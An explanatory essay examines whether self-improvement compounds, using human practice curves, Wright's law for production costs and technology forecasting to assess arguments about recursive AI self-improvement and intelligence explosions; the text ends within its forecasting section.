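# Learning Curves and the Claim That Self-Improvement Compounds

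## The claim that learning compounds, and the argument against it

A learning curve is a graph of performance against experience, such as a typist's speed against hours of practice, or the cost of an aircraft against the number already built. Psychologists have drawn these curves since the 1880s and engineers since the 1930s. Most show large gains early and small ones later. A popular belief, however, is that learning compounds like interest on savings, so that people who have learned more also learn faster. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now help build their successors. AI could improve ever faster if that work compounds, but improvement should slow if the work follows the usual learning curve.

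In the popular version of the claim, someone who gets 1% better each day for a year ends up 37.8 times better, because 1.01 to the power 365 is 37.8. James Clear gives this figure in the self-help book *Atomic Habits* and calls habits "the compound interest of self-improvement". Steve Garrity, founder of Hearsay Systems, describes office posters showing the same calculation and explains it the same way in a recorded talk for Stanford eCorner, *Make Yourself 1% Better Every Day* (2018).

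More serious versions of the claim leave out the arithmetic and give a reason why learning would compound. Paul Graham (2023), a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in an essay on superlinear returns that "knowledge grows exponentially", because people who know more find new things easier to learn. The statistician I. J. Good had applied a similar idea to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with each system building a better one. A process in which AI systems help to develop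 better AI systems, which then help more, is now called recursive self-improvement.

### Compound growth, power laws and limits

Compounding is growth in which each round adds a constant or rising percentage of the current level. At a constant percentage g, performance after N rounds is (1 + g) to the power N times the starting level. A learner who instead adds 1% of the *starting* level each day reaches only 4.65 times that level after a year, and by then the daily gain has shrunk to about 0.2% of the current level.

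Compounding can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth at a constant percentage is also not acceleration in the strict sense. The stronger claim about AI is that the percentage itself keeps rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that a technology's growth rate rises with its level while outside inputs stay fixed. For AI, those inputs include human researchers and computing power.

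Most learning data instead follow a power law, in which performance equals N to the power b. N is experience, measured as the cumulative number of repetitions, units produced or units of research effort, and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of experience multiplies performance by 2 to the power b, however much experience came before. Engineers usually express the same relation as a fall in cost or time. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that get cheaper with experience, defines the progress ratio as the cost after cumulative production doubles divided by the cost before. That ratio equals 2 to the power minus b. On an 80% curve, each doubling reduces cost or time to 80% of its previous level, and b is about 0.32.

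A power law with an exponent like this one has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of experience brings a smaller proportional gain than the one before. This is consistent with an equal gain per doubling, because each doubling takes as much new experience as all the experience before it. A learner on a power law can always become twice as fast again, given enough repetitions.

Another curve, the exponential approach to a fixed limit, has a ceiling. Each repetition closes a constant share of the gap between present performance and the best possible. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds at first and can never take less than 20, and each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The time falls to 92 seconds after one repetition, about 48 after ten and 20.4 after fifty. Further practice can then save less than half a second. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues,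 2018) compares this curve with a power law as descriptions of human practice. Psychologists call the curve the "exponential law", a name that makes it easy to confuse with compound growth, where the constant percentage applies to the level already reached. In the exponential law, the percentage applies to the remaining gap, so each gain is smaller than the last.

### One repetition a day

The difference between compounding and a power law is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose two learners start at the same speed. One gets 1% faster every day, while the other performs a task once a day on an 80% curve.

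| Day | Speed at 1% a day | Speed on an 80% curve | Gain from one more day on the 80% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 32 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.0% |
| 165 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2% |
| 365 | 37.8 | 6.7 | 0.09% |
| 3,650 | about 6 quadrillion | 14 | 0.009% |

The last column is roughly b/N, the learning exponent divided by the number of repetitions so far. It drops below 1% after about day 32, since 0.32 divided by 32 is 1%. After a year, the learner on the 80% curve is about 6.7 times faster than at the start, and nine more years of daily practice only about double that, to 14 times. This learner first doubles in speed by about day 9, doubles again by day 74 and again by day 639, and needs about 15 years to reach the fourth doubling. The learner who gains 1% a day doubles every 70 days without end, so the ten-year figure for that learner is absurd as a description of any human skill.

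For more than five months, though, the learner on the 80% curve is ahead, so a stretch of rapid improvement is poor evidence of compounding. Detecting compounding takes a longer record, one that shows whether the percentage gain persists as experience accumulates.

### Gain per repetition and gain per day

The comparison fixed practice at one repetition a day, so the gain per repetition equaled the gain per day. A learning curve gives the gain per unit of experience, but claims about acceleration concern the gain per unit of calendar time, which also depends on how fast experience accumulates.

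Performance can compound even if the learning curve stays the same. For the learner on the 80% curve to get 1% faster every day, total experience must grow by about 3.1% a day, doubling about every 22 days. Starting from one repetition, the learner needs about 79,000 by the end of the year, including about 2,400 on the last day.

Few people could practise like that, but a growing industry can expand its output for decades. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Sahal, writing in 1979, with observing that if cumulative production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially over time, the two are related by a power law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) likewise notes that a power law in experience and a steady percentage fall per year can both hold for one technology. The same improvement can therefore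 look like compounding when measured over time and like diminishing returns when measured per unit produced.

With AI, the pace of work could depend on what the work has already achieved. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time they need. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. The gain per unit of research is assumed to stay constant, so all of the acceleration comes from research getting done sooner. That assumption is generous, because gains fall along real learning curves. Whether a faster pace can outweigh falling gains depends on how steeply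 the gains fall and how much faster new experience arrives as performance improves.

### The argument in four premises

The sceptics' case against compounding in AI then runs as follows.

1. For AI capability to compound, each round of improvement must bring a constant or rising proportional gain.
2. Measured learning shows falling proportional gains.
3. AI self-improvement is learning of the same kind.
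4. Nothing in the feedback loop from AI to AI research makes up for the fall.

So self-improvement will slow.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of compounding, and it matters because shrinking gains can limit total improvement. Suppose one generation of AI improves on its predecessor by 20%, the next by 10%, the next by 5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The total improvement over the starting level never exceeds about 46%, however many generations follow. Not all shrinking gains have such a limit, and those along a power law shrink too slowly to have one. "Slow" in the conclusion therefore means that the growth rate falls, though improvement could still continue for a long time and go a long way.

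Premise 2 is a well-supported empirical generalisation. Evans and colleagues describe large early gains followed by diminishing returns across many practised tasks, and production costs fall in a similar pattern in many industries. But these data measure gains per repetition or per unit produced, whereas premise 1 is about rounds of improvement over time, so the argument needs premise 4 to connect the two.

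The best support for premise 3 comes from Thorstad, who compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer to catch. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may have advantages over human researchers, such as handling large stocks of knowledge, but holds that the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI systems would face the same remaining problems. This seems right, but Thorstad adds that diminishing research productivity concerns what a *fixed* amount of research yields, not how much research AI systems could supply. His point therefore supports premise 3 but not premise 4.

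From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* makes a blunter version of the argument. It claims that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, and puts the probability of runaway self-improvement far below 0.01%. To the objection that AI is special because it produces tools for its own research, the essay has a good answer, which is that other fields do so too. Microscopes and particle accelerators made science more efficient, and commercial products brought in money for more research, yet returns still diminished. But those tools sped up only part of the work, and people did the rest. A record made up entirely of such fields is weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all the research itself, and no count of cases could yield a figure as small as 0.01%.

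Premise 4 is the least secure. The AI researcher François Chollet defended it with an early model in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). In this model, each discovery by a self-improving AI shortens the search for the next one, but each is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The accumulated speed-up levels off while the value of new discoveries keeps shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing computing resources, the AI could make linear progress.

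The result depends on that constant factor, which gives a much steeper decline than a power law. Chollet derived it from a simulation with a finite pool of discoveries of random value and difficulty. Successive researchers, each limited to the same total effort, chose the best set they could from the discoveries that remained. The first earned 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Those are drops of 61% and then 21%, whereas a constant factor would make the percentages equal. The simulation supports the claim that easy discoveries go first, but it gives much weaker support to the rate of decline that the conclusion needs.

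Another defence of the sceptical view does not rely on premise 4. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that in an intelligence explosion each improvement should take less effort than the one before. Since the leading laboratories have had to spend more and more, it concludes that AI progress is ordinary large-scale engineering. But an explosion is possible even if each improvement takes more effort than the last, provided that the supply of effort grows faster still. Rising spending is evidence for diminishing returns, and so for premise 2 as applied to AI, but it does not settle whether a feedback loop could increase the supply of effort fast enough to compensate.

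Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* disputes one of the assumptions behind recursive self-improvement, that the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. It argues that as developers put more computing power and more AI agents on a problem, more of the work is repetition or waste. The essay predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that progress will look more linear than exponential. This argument is a reason to doubt that the loop makes up for falling gains, but it is a strong one only with an estimate of how much efficiency is lost.

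### Naive and serious claims of compounding

The argument is stronger against naive claims of compounding, which assume a constant rate of gain and give no mechanism that would keep it constant. The 1%-a-day claim is naive, and its own illustrations do not support it. Clear's example is the British cycling team, whose coaches looked for 1% improvements in everything from saddles and massage gels to pillows. Those are single gains in many separate parts. If fifty parts each improved by 1% and the effects multiplied, the whole would improve by 64%, and any further gain would have to come from another part. Garrity's example in the Stanford eCorner talk is learning keyboard shortcuts for email, which takes five or ten minutes and saves ten minutes every day afterwards. The return is excellent, but the saving stays at ten minutes a day. It would compound only if the learner spent the saved time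 learning more shortcuts, and if each new one saved at least as large a share of the remaining work.

Graham names a mechanism, that knowledge makes further learning easier, but does not estimate how strong it is. His claim that growth is exponential whenever how well people do depends on how well they have done is too general. As Ord explains, if doubling the present level less than doubles the rate of gain, growth is slower than exponential, even if the rate still rises with the level. Similarly, Good argues that better machines design better machines, but does not estimate how much better or how soon.

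Chalmers tries to fill this gap in the argument with an assumption, which Thorstad quotes as the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. On Chalmers's account, a modest difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. The objection is fair, because one early observation cannot show that later increases in intelligence will bring proportionate increases in design ability.

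A claim of compounding is not naive if it specifies a mechanism and weighs it against diminishing returns, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does. The analysis accepts that better AI software takes ever more research effort. It compares the recent rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of researchers, and finds that software has probably improved faster. In its model, AI that fully automated the research would then improve at an accelerating pace, even with fixed computing power. This directly contradicts premise 4, but the conclusion depends on the measurements being right. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, cautions that observed gains over a few generations of self-improving AI do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation does not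 necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

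## How people improve with practice

Premise 2 of the sceptics' argument is that measured learning shows falling proportional gains, and the first evidence for it comes from studies of people. Almost every long record of practice shows a slowdown, and psychologists mainly dispute its shape. Gains could still compound if learners switched to better methods often enough to keep the percentage gain from falling, or if learning one thing made the next quicker to learn.

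### The power law of practice

The psychologist George Snoddy reported the first power law of practice in 1926. His participants traced a figure while watching their hand in a mirror, and Snoddy scored their errors. In 1959, the British psychologist Edward Crossman extended the law to the time a task takes. Crossman credited a Dutch researcher named de Jong, as Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019) recount in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*. He gathered records of people adding digits, sorting cards, learning mazes, working a lathe and crossing out every letter e in nonsense French. When he plotted time against practice with logarithmic scales on both axes, each record came close to a straight line. A power law is a straight line on such a graph, and the line's slope gives the learning exponent b.

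Crossman's best-known data came from ten women who operated cigar-making machines in one factory. After ten million cigars, the time per cigar was still falling slightly. In some later retellings, the curve flattens at the machine's minimum cycle time, but Rosenbaum and Janczyk, who went back to Crossman's article and doctoral thesis, report no final level.

The cigar curve is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because it compares women with different amounts of experience instead of following each woman for years. If slow workers tended to leave, the experienced women may have been faster than average from the start, and the curve would overstate the effect of practice.

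Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom drew a general law from the scattered results in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981). They examined 15 experiments on tasks ranging from motor skills and memory decisions to problem solving. According to Evans and colleagues, a power law fitted the averaged data from all 15 experiments better than an exponential approach to a limit. Newell and Rosenbloom's fitted exponents ranged from less than 0.1 to 0.81. Five of these exponents are listed below, with the amount of practice each implies.

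| Task | Learning exponent (b) | Time or errors left after experience doubles | Growth in experience needed to halve time or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigar making | 0.21 | 86% | 27-fold |
| Mirror tracing | 0.26 | 84% | 14-fold |
| Pressing buttons to match ten lights | 0.32 | 80% | 9-fold |
| Reading inverted text | 0.44 | 74% | 5-fold |
| Searching for any of ten targets | 0.81 | 57% | 2.4-fold |

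The exponents differ widely, but improvement slows on all of these curves. On the cigar curve, a worker who had already made ten million cigars would need to make nearly half a million more to get 1% faster.

### Why each gain takes longer

Crossman explained the law as a search by trial and error. A worker has many possible methods for making each movement, tries them more or less at random, and keeps any that are faster than the best so far. Faster methods become harder to find as the best so far improves.

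Suppose a learner picks a method at random from the same large pool on each attempt. The chance that attempt number n beats all the earlier ones is 1/n, which is 10% at the tenth attempt and 0.1% at the thousandth. On average, the learner then finds about 0.7 improvements each time the number of attempts doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If each improvement cuts the time the task takes by a similar proportion, that time falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

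Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated this kind of search, with 2,000 attempts per run and 2,000 runs. Most improvements came early, as expected. A power function and an exponential function each accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the timing of the improvements. The shape of a learning curve is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it.

Newell and Rosenbloom's own explanation was chunking, which means grouping items that often occur together into a single unit in memory. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) set it out in *Learning by Chunking*, using an experiment by the psychologist Robert Seibel. A participant faced ten lights and ten buttons. On each trial, some of the lights came on in one of 1,023 patterns, and the participant pressed the matching buttons. Response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

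The theory has four parts. First, people store what they learn as chunks and build new chunks from existing ones. Second, people handle one chunk faster than its separate parts, so someone who sees three lit lights as a single pattern responds sooner than someone who takes them one by one. Third, people form new chunks at a constant average rate. Fourth, large patterns recur less often than small ones.

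The learner keeps acquiring chunks at the same rate, but improvement slows because each new chunk is useful less often than those before it. In Seibel's task, a chunk that covers the state of two particular lights is useful on about one trial in four, a chunk for five lights on about one in 32, and a chunk for all ten on one in 1,023.

Rosenbloom and Newell built chunking into a computer model that needed 13 processing steps per trial plus 31 for each pattern it handled. At first it learned far too quickly, and would have mastered all 1,023 patterns within three or four passes. They therefore gave it only a 1% chance of learning a chunk at each opportunity, and its times then followed a power law over 72,633 simulated trials. The simulation shows that chunking can produce the curve, although they chose the 1% figure to slow the model down. With five lights lit, practice can make the model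 at most 3.8 times as fast, because it starts at 168 steps and can't go below 44.

Graham's compounding claim relies on knowledge building on knowledge. Chunking works this way, since every large chunk consists of smaller ones, yet the gains still shrink. To keep the gains from shrinking, larger patterns would have to save enough time to make up for being rarer.

### How averaging can create a power law

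The early studies mostly averaged results across participants, and Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that this averaging had produced the power law. They fitted a separate curve to each person's results in each condition, using 17 data sets from tasks that included visual search, counting and mental arithmetic. In most cases, an exponential approach to a limit fitted better than a power law.

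Two hypothetical learners each take 100 seconds to do a task at first, and neither can ever do it in less than 20. In each session, the fast learner halves the gap between their current time and 20 seconds, and the slow learner reduces it by 5%. Both learners' times therefore follow exact exponential curves.

| Sessions completed | Fast learner (seconds) | Slow learner (seconds) | Average (seconds) | Share of the average gap closed in the next session |
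|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 96 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 22.5 | 81.9 | 52.2 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 67.9 | 44.0 | 5.1% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 48.7 | 34.3 | 5.0% |

The last column falls from 27.5% to 5%, although neither learner's own share changes. Both learners contribute to the average improvement early on, but after about ten sessions the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so nearly all the improvement comes from the slow one. A falling share distinguishes a power law from an exponential, so a psychologist who saw only the averages would conclude that people were losing the ability to learn.

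The share soon settles at 5% with two learners, but it keeps falling for much longer with many learners of different speeds. If their learning rates follow a gamma distribution, which is common and skewed, the average gap after N sessions is exactly the starting gap times (1 + cN) to the power −s, where c and s describe the spread of the rates. This is a power law apart from a small shift at the start.

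The same arithmetic can apply within one person. Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu, in *Human learning*, discuss how several exponential processes with different time scales can add up to a power law. (Karl Newell, a movement scientist, is not the Allen Newell of the chunking theory.) A pianist, for example, might learn the notes of a piece in days and the fine timing over years. So one person's improvement can follow a power law even if every part of the skill has a limit.

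Other researchers have since found Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's result in Snoddy's mirror-tracing task. Rosenbaum and Janczyk describe a 2007 repetition with 16 people, in which an exponential curve fitted individuals' data better than a power law did, but a power law fitted their averaged data better.

Evans and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2000 paper, reanalyzed the same 17 data sets in 2018. To rule out the possibility that the exponential had fitted better only because it was more flexible, they used a method that corrects for flexibility. They also allowed for a slow start. In their formula, the share of the original gap remaining after N trials is (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(kN)), where k is the learning rate and τ sets the length of the delay. When τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential.

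An exponential was the best fit for 15 of the 17 data sets, with a delay in 11 cases and without one in four. A power law with a delay was the best fit for the other two, both from mental arithmetic, though only very slightly in one case.

The delay matters for the compounding claim because it allows improvement to accelerate. A learner with k of 0.1 and τ of 9 closes about 1% of the remaining gap per trial at first, and that share then climbs towards 10%. Each trial saves more time than the one before until about trial 22, and less from then on. Anyone who stopped measuring at trial 20 would see accelerating improvement and no sign that it was about to slow.

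### Why an exponential is worse for compounding

The compounding claim is harder to defend if learning follows an exponential curve instead of a power law. An exponential learner does not lose the ability to learn, but a fixed limit on speed means that speed can double only a limited number of times, whereas a power law without a floor always leaves room for another doubling.

Evans and colleagues' fits show how low the limit can be. For one person practising a sequence of key presses, the exponential curve gave a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after unlimited practice. The person could therefore never become more than 3.7 times as fast, which is less than two doublings. The power law fitted to the same data gave 15.9 seconds at the start and 0.11 seconds in the end. Nobody could complete a complex sequence of key presses in a tenth of a second, so the power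 law was wrong about the long run, even though it looked reasonable over the trials in between. In an alphabet arithmetic task, where people check sums such as "F + 9 = O" by counting through the letters, one participant's limit was about 6.8 times the starting speed.

These limits come from simple laboratory tasks scored by reaction time, where fingers and nerves can only move so fast. A skill such as proving theorems may have no comparable limit. Crossman's cigar makers also showed no levelling-off after far more practice than any laboratory study provides. There is good evidence that single, well-defined skills have ceilings when the method stays the same, but much weaker evidence about how far a person can go by changing methods or moving to harder tasks.

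### Plateaus, leaps and new methods

In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter studied people learning telegraphy and found plateaus, long stretches with little or no improvement. Plateaus are a problem for any law that predicts smooth improvement with practice, especially when a sudden improvement follows. Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear in experiments where people can rest and learn the best method at the outset. This suggests that many plateaus occur when a learner has made most of the progress a poor method allows and has not yet found a better one.

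Individuals often improve in leaps even when the group average is smooth. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise Power Laws in Individual Learning Curves*, analysed the learning curves of 25,280 people, each with 500 scores from one of four cognitive tasks. As the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes, a power law fitted the group averages closely, but a single smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals (depending on the task), and the rest improved in steps.

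Donner and Hardy described the steps with a series of power laws. Improvement slows within each one, then performance drops briefly before the next begins, which usually ends up higher than the last. They interpreted each power law as one strategy and each drop as a switch to another. This is plausible, but they inferred the strategies from the scores, and a change in effort or attention could also produce a step.

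Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, use temporary drops in performance to look for periods when a person may be inventing a new method. A person is at first worse with a new method than with the old one, so performance dips, then leaps if the new method succeeds. The paper's examples include reanalyses of two classic records of individual performance.

The transition can also be incomplete. Evans and colleagues examined data from the psychologist Timothy Rickard on difficult alphabet arithmetic, where people begin by counting through the letters and later remember the answer. Sharp transitions appeared in 71% of the practice series. In about half of all the series, the transition was incomplete, and people sometimes went back to slow counting long after they had begun to remember answers. Even the delayed exponential could not describe these series adequately.

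Some slumps have a cause outside the learner. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a long learning process in a simple assembly task and found that the power law was only a first approximation. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and their work surroundings. A worker who has become faster may, for instance, need the parts laid out differently, as well as more practice, to keep improving.

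The most impressive leaps come from one person who found several new methods. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) trained a student, known as S.F., to repeat lists of random digits. His span rose from a normal seven or so digits to about 80 after some 250 hours of practice. S.F. was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became a very fast mile of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. He later organised these groups into larger ones, which let him recall them in order.

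S.F.'s span doubled about three and a half times, far more than repetition with one method had achieved in the key-press data. But compounding isn't needed to explain even this improvement. If he had added the same number of digits every hour, his hourly gain would have fallen from about 4% of his span at the start to less than 0.4% at the end. If his span had compounded at a constant rate, he would have been adding digits more than ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

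New methods restore compounding only if the learner keeps finding them. To match someone who gets 1% faster each day, a person who relied entirely on new methods would need one that was twice as good every 70 days, indefinitely. Crossman's search model predicts that improvements instead become harder to find. After 1,000 random attempts, a learner has only about a one-half chance of finding any improvement in the next 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, it takes another 10,000 to have the same chance. People search more intelligently than this, as S.F. did when he borrowed from running, so the model probably understates what a good learner can find, but it still shows that new methods can become scarce without running out.

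The group averages in Donner and Hardy's data are a more direct test. Averaging hides when each person's leaps happened, but it keeps the gains from them. If new methods had kept most people's percentage gains constant, the averages would have curved upwards, and even a few people whose scores compounded would eventually have dominated the total. Instead the averages followed a power law, so improvement slowed over 500 scores even with the leaps included. The test covers only fairly simple tasks with fixed rules, where there may be few good strategies to find.

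### Learning to learn

The more serious form of the compounding claim is that learning speeds up later learning. Measuring improvement on one task cannot show whether this is true, because a person could have diminishing returns in every skill and still learn each new skill faster than the last.

*The Formation of Learning Sets* (Harry Harlow, 1949) reports the clearest demonstration that this can happen. Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys 344 problems in succession. Each problem used a new pair of objects, and food was always under the same one, whether it was on the left or the right. The first choice had to be a guess, but it revealed which object covered the food, so a perfect learner would always be right from the second trial onwards. On the early problems, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial and improved slowly over many trials. By the end of the series, they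 chose correctly on the second trial well over 90% of the time. They had learned how to solve this type of problem, an ability Harlow called a learning set.

Harlow's result is evidence for the mechanism behind compounding, because the monkeys became much faster at learning. This improvement has a limit, since a monkey that needs only one trial to learn the answer cannot learn any faster. The learning set also applied to one family of problems, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it made the monkeys quicker at unrelated tasks.

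The gains from practice can be narrow. After S.F. had practiced memorizing digits for about three months, the experimenters switched him to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). He had learned to remember digits as running times, a method he couldn't use for letters.

Education research has tested on a much larger scale whether knowledge makes learning easier. If it does, students who know more at the start of a course should gain more from it. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier et al., 2022) combined 8,776 effect sizes from studies that measured knowledge before and after learning. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.53, so students who started ahead usually finished ahead, but this doesn't show that their lead grew.

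Simonsmeier and colleagues tested whether students who know more learn faster by using the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieves. A student who goes from 20% to 60% on a test has closed half of the gap to full marks, and so has one who goes from 60% to 80%. The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was −0.06, which is practically zero. Students who knew more closed about the same share of their gap as the others, but they gained fewer marks because their gap was smaller.

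This is close to what the exponential law predicts, and it counts against any general rule that knowledge speeds up learning. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the correlation from a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.69 to 0.62, so knowledgeable students learn much more in some settings and much less in others. Knowledge can make new material easier to understand, but it can also bring misconceptions or leave a student with little to gain from the lesson. Tests with a maximum mark are also poor at detecting compounding, because nobody can score above 100%.

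Koedinger and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by measuring how much students gained from each practice opportunity. In *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, they analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 data sets, collected by online practice systems in mathematics, science and language courses. Before practice, students in the lower half answered about 55% of questions correctly and those in the upper half about 75%, but their learning rates were strikingly similar. A typical student gained about 2.5 percentage points in accuracy per opportunity, or 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which allows for improvement being harder near 100%.

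At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs about three. The second student gets there sooner because of the head start, since both learn at nearly the same speed. If earlier learning compounded, students who had already learned more should have gained more from each opportunity, but Koedinger and colleagues found little sign of this.

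In these data, the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant percentage, since a gain of 0.1 in log odds at each opportunity multiplies the odds by about 1.1. Accuracy approaches 100%, and near that ceiling each opportunity removes about a tenth of the remaining errors. The same learning therefore looks like compound growth when measured in odds, but like an exponential approach to a limit when measured in accuracy.

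The students in Koedinger and colleagues' data were mostly practising small, well-defined skills, and the systems they used gave help after mistakes. This help may even out differences that would appear if students had to work out the material alone. The study is strong evidence that people who already know more do not automatically gain more from practice, but we can infer little from it about research, where nobody supplies the answers.

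Early advantages sometimes widen, and reading is the best-known example. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 1986 that children who read well enjoy it more, read more, and so learn more words, which makes further reading easier. He called this a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. *Individual Differences in Reading Development* (Pfost and colleagues, 2014), a review of 25 years of studies, found no strong support for a general pattern of either widening or narrowing differences. Widening was more common in vocabulary, in the speed and accuracy of decoding words, and in combined reading scores, provided that the tests measured children precisely at all levels.

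Stanovich's explanation depends partly on how much children read, and the gap between readers can widen this way without any change in the learning curve. Suppose two children improve along the same 80% curve, and one always reads ten times as much as the other. The child who reads more is then about 2.1 times as good, and this ratio stays the same over the years. It grows only if the ratio of their total reading also grows, for example because each gain in skill leads the better reader to read still more.

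## How factories and technologies improve with experience

Production costs usually follow a power law too, with each further saving taking more output than the last. This happens even though a factory has more ways to improve than a person practising one skill, and so would seem more likely to keep its percentage gains from falling. It can buy machines, rearrange the work and replace its managers, and its engineers can redesign the product.

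### Wright's law

The engineer Theodore Wright published the best-known production curve in 1936. He plotted the labour needed to build aircraft against the number built, and found that it fell by about 20% each time that number doubled. The relation, known as Wright's law, is

cost = C × N^(−b)

where C is the cost of the first aircraft, N is the number built so far and b is the learning exponent. As *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes, Wright meant the *average* labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. The table applies his version to an 80% curve on which the first aircraft costs 100.

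| Aircraft built | Average cost so far | Cost of the latest aircraft | Fall in the average from building one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 45 | 7% |
| 100 | 22.7 | 15.4 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 0.03% |

Many later studies apply the formula to single units instead, so that the second column gives the cost of the latest aircraft. The choice matters little in the long run, because in Wright's version the cost of the latest aircraft soon settles at about 68% of the average, and both figures then fall by a fifth with each doubling.

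*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) reports that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and that military planners had already used the idea for at least a decade. Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design, not improvement from new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* describes another single product whose cost followed Wright's law well for a time, Ford's Model T, which stayed in production for almost two decades.

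The rate of improvement varies widely. In 1984, the management researchers John Dutton and Annie Thomas collected 108 progress ratios from 22 field studies. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) cites their survey for a typical ratio of 80%, but the individual ratios ranged from about 55% to slightly more than 100%. A ratio above 100% means that cost rises with experience. After ten doublings of experience, or about a thousandfold growth, a product's cost falls to 0.25% of its initial level on a 55% curve, 11% on an 80% curve, and 60% on a 95% curve.

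Even the steepest of these curves has diminishing returns per unit. If cost fell by a constant percentage with each unit, the progress ratio would improve with every doubling. For example, if cost fell by 20% between the 100th and 200th units, it would fall by 36% between the 200th and 400th, 59% between the 400th and 800th, and 83% between the 800th and 1,600th. If a factory's gains compounded with each unit, this pattern would appear within a few doublings, and Wright's law would describe its costs badly.

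### Forecasting the cost of 62 technologies

Many curves fit past data well, so a stricter test is whether a formula can predict costs it was not fitted to. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy equipment and beer. Each had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast costs for later years, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

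The researchers began with six formulas. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, and its generalised form predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Goddard's formula uses only the current year's output, as if all savings came from producing on a larger scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's formulas, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's. This last formula fitted past data well but predicted so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

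Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but they were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* later found a similarly small advantage for Wright's law, and found that when one formula missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The two formulas agree so closely because production of nearly all the technologies grew roughly exponentially, so a fall in cost with experience looks like a steady fall per year.

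The formulas are only moderately accurate. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009 and forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That 27-fold range is too wide to distinguish a power law from a curve that slowly flattens towards a floor.

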